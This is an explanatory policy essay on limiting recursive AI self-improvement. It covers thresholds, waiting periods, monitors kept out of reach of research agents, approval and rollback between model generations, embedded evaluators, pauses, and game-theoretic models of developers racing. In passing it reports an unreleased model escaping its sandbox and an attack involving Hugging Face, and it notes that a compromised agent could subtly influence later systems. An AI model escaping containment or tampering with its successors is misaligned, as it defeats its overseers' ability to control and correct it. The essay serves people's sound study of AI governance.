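Outsiders also have to trust that the company follows its own rule. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that the exemption for safety work depends on Anthropic's own distinction between safety and capability research.

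Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI but writes his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, in a personal capacity, worries about rules that go too far. He distinguishes weak recursion from strong recursion. In weak recursion, a technology is a key input in making better versions of itself, as when railways carried the materials for more railways. In strong recursion, a technology autonomously plans and develops its successor. Ball sees ample evidence of weak recursion in AI and almost none of strong recursion. METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, and he suspects that people usually specify such tasks.

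Ball supports laws that keep people in control of AI development. But he thinks fear of runaway self-improvement could lead to rules that treat any use of AI to improve AI as suspect and block progress in fields such as biomedicine. Such rules could also make AI less safe, because every frontier company relies on AI to monitor agents and do safety research. The exemption in Amodei's plan partly addresses this concern. But Ball notes that research on alignment and on the inner workings of models can also make them more capable, so the exemption will be hard to apply. The two disagree less about the goal than about which uses of AI to restrict. Amodei would restrict some weak recursion for a limited time to prevent the strong kind.

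### Thresholds and checkpoints

A waiting period starts when a model is finished. Companies also set capability thresholds, which are meant to trigger stronger precautions once a model can do certain things or research reaches a certain speed. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing catastrophic risks, defines one such threshold as "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Hyperdimensional reports that Anthropic told investors before going public that it "may imminently meet" that definition.

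It can be hard to tell whether a developer has crossed such a threshold. If the threshold were a factor of two, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 for Anthropic would not show whether the company had crossed it. Reviewers would also have to estimate how much of the speed-up came from AI, which METR could only guess.

The April 2025 edition of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had two thresholds for AI self-improvement. A model reached "High", which required stronger security, if it helped as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. It reached "Critical" if it could fully automate AI research, or if, for several months running, a generational improvement took only a fifth of the time it took in 2024. OpenAI then had to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. GPT-6.2 Astra has reached "High". The fivefold speed-up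 in the "Critical" threshold is far more than the doubling that METR found at Anthropic, although the two measures are not the same, so AI development could accelerate a great deal before a threshold like this required a halt.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, also dated 30 November, argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. InfoCom reports that these limits could change as confidence in safety techniques grows, and that the criteria for passing the first limit would focus on whether people can still monitor the models. Monitoring is a sensible place to start, because developers can test it with planted misbehaviour and need it to detect other failures. But OpenAI leaves open who would enforce the limits. Its published perplexity scores also come from internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them, and they are hard to compare with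 other companies' scores.

Amodei would let the authorities block the training or use of models that pass capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. He gives no figures for the thresholds, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. He also wants risk assessments whenever a company starts to train a frontier model or use one internally. These early assessments matter for self-improvement because a model can affect its successor long before the public gets access to either.

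Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project think case-by-case regulation of this kind will fail, because neither scientists nor regulators can reliably determine how dangerous a model may become. Common Dreams quotes their warning of "safety-washing", in which companies carry on dangerously with official approval. They have identified the main weakness of safety thresholds, which determine when someone has to produce evidence but don't improve that evidence. An authority can measure whether a model is more capable than before, but it can't decide whether the model's safeguards have kept pace without the assurance that is missing.

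thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, asks who would audit the risk assessments and decide whether they are good enough. He expects a company that wanted to game them to find this fairly easy. He also points out that Anthropic already maintains a separate framework to comply with a Californian law, alongside its own policy.

A law against full self-improvement also needs a workable definition of it. Jackson's *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US nonprofit, discusses how to distinguish routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement and which configurations call for stronger safeguards. Configuration matters because the same model can fit either category, depending, for example, on whether it can start training runs without human approval.

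Regulators would need information from inside the companies to apply any such line. In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) found no disclosed system that sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. But they also found that companies do not systematically report how much of their research they have automated, how much computing power goes to AI-directed experiments, or how much of their models' improvement comes from AI-generated ideas. Without such figures, an outsider would probably not learn that a company had crossed the line until afterwards.

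### Limits on the loop itself

Developers can also restrict the process of self-improvement. The most basic restriction, as with runtime monitors, is to keep the checks where the system cannot change them. This is hard with AI research agents, which, as Sarma and colleagues point out, already have an insider's access to a company's most sensitive code, data and models. An attacker who took over such an agent could also subtly influence later systems. Developers therefore need separate accounts, machines and staff for the checks.

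Anthropic has begun to require special computing clusters with tightly restricted access for its most sensitive models, according to Mynavi News. It has also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports. This number alone does not show how many remain. One way to estimate that is to have two teams search independently and compare their lists. If the teams find n₁ and n₂ flaws, and m flaws appear on both lists, the estimated total is:

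n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose each team finds 1,000 flaws. If both teams found 900 of the same flaws, the estimated total is about 1,111, of which they have found 1,100. If they found only 500 of the same flaws, the estimated total is 2,000 and about 500 are still undiscovered. The method underestimates the total when some flaws are so subtle that both teams tend to miss them, and a more capable successor might find the flaws they missed.

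A second restriction is human approval between generations. The National Law Review's *When AI Runs Itself* notes that most governance frameworks assume a person can observe, evaluate and intervene, which may no longer hold in the next phase of AI development. It recommends that companies make named people responsible, as financial regulators do for automated systems. This gives the approver a stronger reason to refuse a doubtful successor, but doesn't make them better at recognising one. Approval is a stronger safeguard if the approver writes down, before the tests, which results would lead to a refusal. Otherwise a capable system may be able to explain away each bad result.

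Reversibility, the third restriction, limits the harm from a wrong approval. Developers keep the previous generation and return to it if the new one misbehaves. This makes up for weak assurance as long as they notice the problem before it does lasting harm. But restoring an old version doesn't recover stolen data, delete copies of the new model on other people's computers or repair the code it wrote for customers. When OpenAI's alarm went off in July, the attack on Hugging Face was already over, so going back to an older model would not have helped Hugging Face.

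Even inside the company, a rollback may be incomplete, because the restored version will use any training data, shared tools or stored instructions that the rejected generation changed. OpenAI's guidelines recommend tracing these changes, which is easier if developers keep everything a new generation writes separate until they accept that generation.

### Embedded evaluators

In his September 2026 essay, Amodei called for outside evaluators who work inside AI companies with much the same access as employees. They would verify that a company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as finished models. He cited banking as a precedent, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its competitors, and OpenAI followed. Ball also supports the idea.

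Evaluators cannot test controls under conditions that do not exist yet, so they do little to address novelty. They improve the part of assurance that depends on evidence others can examine. With access to records of computing jobs, for example, an evaluator could check whether Anthropic keeps a new model out of capability research for 14 days. Evaluators may also learn of failures that a company would not have published. In 2026, months passed before the public learned of the attacks on the German wiki and RubyGems.

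thezvi calls the commitment excellent but doubts that it has entirely survived contact with reality. Companies let evaluators in, but withhold some access to protect their intellectual property. OpenAI's narrow arrangement with its assessors and Anthropic's redactions of METR's report are both examples of this. Access also gives evaluators no power to stop anything, and for that reason Amodei wants it alongside a public authority that can. Charlie Bullock of LawAI agrees with much of Amodei's essay but doubts that Anthropic will lobby for it. In Common Dreams' account, he notes that the only federal bill its lobbyists have promoted would have overridden some state laws and restricted the government's ability to block dangerous models.

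### Pauses and bans

Stopping the development of new models also narrows the gap in assurance, because the system under test no longer changes. Researchers can then gather evidence about one generation without having to show that the next modification preserves safety. A pause does not make existing models safe, and it helps with the next generation only if researchers use the time to develop better methods.

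*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that the company had paused frontier training efforts and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox. In September, OpenAI suspended the training and evaluation of its most capable models. InfoCom reports that OpenAI calls this a competitive sacrifice, made without knowing whether other companies apply comparable standards. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) describes a staff meeting where chief executive Sam Altman discussed a voluntary pause coordinated with rival companies, though agreement may be hard to reach.

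Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and says it will wait longer if its safety work is not far enough along. Amodei said no incident or suspected incident prompted the delay. Smaller research projects continued. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the new one, and that the company had already told investors in October about a delay of more than a month.

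Both companies decided for themselves when to stop and when to resume. They also have reasons to keep any pause short. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* cites reports that Anthropic has committed at least $518 billion to computing infrastructure over the coming decade and cannot cancel about 80% of that. Anthropic would therefore owe roughly $414 billion even if it had no new model to train.

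Others want governments to impose limits. *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self-improvement* (Brakel, 2026), a Future of Life Institute statement, repeats a demand by the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk. He wants countries to press companies to limit recursive self-improvement immediately, until researchers have made it safe. Brakel also wants investment in hardware that could verify a later agreement between the United States and China. In Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules are in place.

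These proposals reverse the burden of proof. After a waiting period, development resumes unless someone finds a reason to object, but under Brakel's limits it resumes only once someone has shown that it is safe. That might never happen if the pessimists about assurance are right. The bill's temporary pause would end with new regulations, which might or might not require a demonstration of safety.

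Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that people can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it believed otherwise. thezvi replies that Amodei does not explain why he believes this or how he would find out if he were wrong. He also wants Amodei to say whether a pause would be desirable if every relevant party joined, since the argument about authoritarian states would then no longer apply.

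A slowdown can also reduce risk without improving the evidence about the models. Noahpinion, an economics newsletter, mentions better security around biological laboratories as one use of the extra time. If a control then fails, the failure does less damage, so people can accept weaker assurance for the same overall risk.

### Conditions for going ahead, and a rival's choice

Conitzer joined a working group that was asked to produce specific, concrete and achievable conditions for going ahead with recursive self-improvement. One member could not imagine any reasonable list and declined to take part. The others were sceptical too, but over two sessions they filled a spreadsheet with conditions, on the understanding that several would probably have to hold at once. Even if each of ten independent conditions had a 90% chance of being met, the chance of meeting them all would be only about 35%.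 Conitzer himself believes that people first need a coherent way to think about such questions.

People at the event also disagreed about whether developers face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by going ahead although all would be better off if nobody did. Conitzer examines this with a game for two parties. A party that starts recursive self-improvement gains a benefit of 1 for itself and causes an expected damage of r to each party. In one version, two such processes cause twice the damage. In the other, the risks are shared completely: either both processes are disastrous or neither is, so a second process adds no risk. The payoffs to one party are:

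| Its own choice | Rival goes ahead | Rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Go ahead, risks add up | 1 − 2r | 1 − r |
| Go ahead, risks are shared | 1 − r | 1 − r |
| Hold back, either version | −r | 0 |

When the risks add up, going ahead changes a party's payoff by 1 − r whatever the rival does, so each party goes ahead if r is below 1. Both would be better off holding back if r is above 1/2, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma only when r lies between 1/2 and 1. At r = 3/4, for instance, each party loses 1/2 if both go ahead, yet each would gain 1/4 by going ahead alone. At r = 1/4 both benefit from going ahead, and at r = 3/2 each does better by holding back.

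Shared risks change the result. If the rival holds back, a party still goes ahead only if r is below 1. But if the rival goes ahead, the party's payoff is 1 − r if it also goes ahead and −r if it holds back, so going ahead is better by 1 however large r is. At r = 3/2, the parties can therefore settle stably on both holding back or both going ahead, although both going ahead gives each a payoff of −1/2.

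Conitzer compares this to two neighbours in a duplex that may be extremely flammable. Both like candles, but neither would light one if the other didn't, because a single candle could burn down the whole house. If one neighbour does light a candle, the other may as well light one too. He suspects that people could end up both lighting candles out of habit, having always lit tiny ones before only large ones were available. AI companies may likewise expect one another to keep developing AI because they always have.

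The game can be extended to show how a rival's choice affects the assurance a party will demand. Let p be the probability that self-improvement goes disastrously wrong and D the damage if it does, so that r = p × D. Let q be the party's estimate of the chance that its rival goes ahead. When the risks are shared, going ahead changes its expected payoff by:

q × 1 + (1 − q) × (1 − r) = 1 − (1 − q) × r

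The party therefore goes ahead if p is below 1/((1 − q) × D). If a disaster would cost each party 100 times the benefit, the limits are:

| Estimated chance that the rival goes ahead | Highest probability of disaster the party accepts |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1% |
| 50% | 2% |
| 90% | 10% |
| 99% | 100% |

A party that is 99% sure of its rival would go ahead with no assurance. Conitzer expects the risks to fall somewhere between adding up and being shared, in which case the limits would rise less steeply.

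The two versions also need different remedies. In the prisoner's dilemma with r = 3/4, a party gains 1/4 by breaking an agreement to hold back, so the penalty for breaking it must be larger than 1/4. With shared risks and r = 3/2, no penalty is necessary, because each party prefers to hold back if it believes the other is more than two-thirds likely to do the same. Embedded evaluators and hardware verification could give each party that confidence, even though they reveal little about how a future model will behave.

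Häggström rejects this kind of calculation. He holds that a company on track to destroy the world should take any chance to delay or prevent that, whatever its competitors do. One party's withdrawal halves the total damage when risks add up, but when risks are shared, withdrawing achieves nothing unless it changes what others do. Häggström supports "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness", a position that includes trying to influence others.

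The parties also have to estimate r, and Conitzer thinks nobody understands the risks well enough to do so. Their errors don't cancel out, because the most optimistic party moves first. Suppose r is really 3/2, and each of five developers independently has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it to be below 1. The chance that at least one goes ahead is then about 41%, and if the risks are shared, its decision gives the other four a reason to follow.
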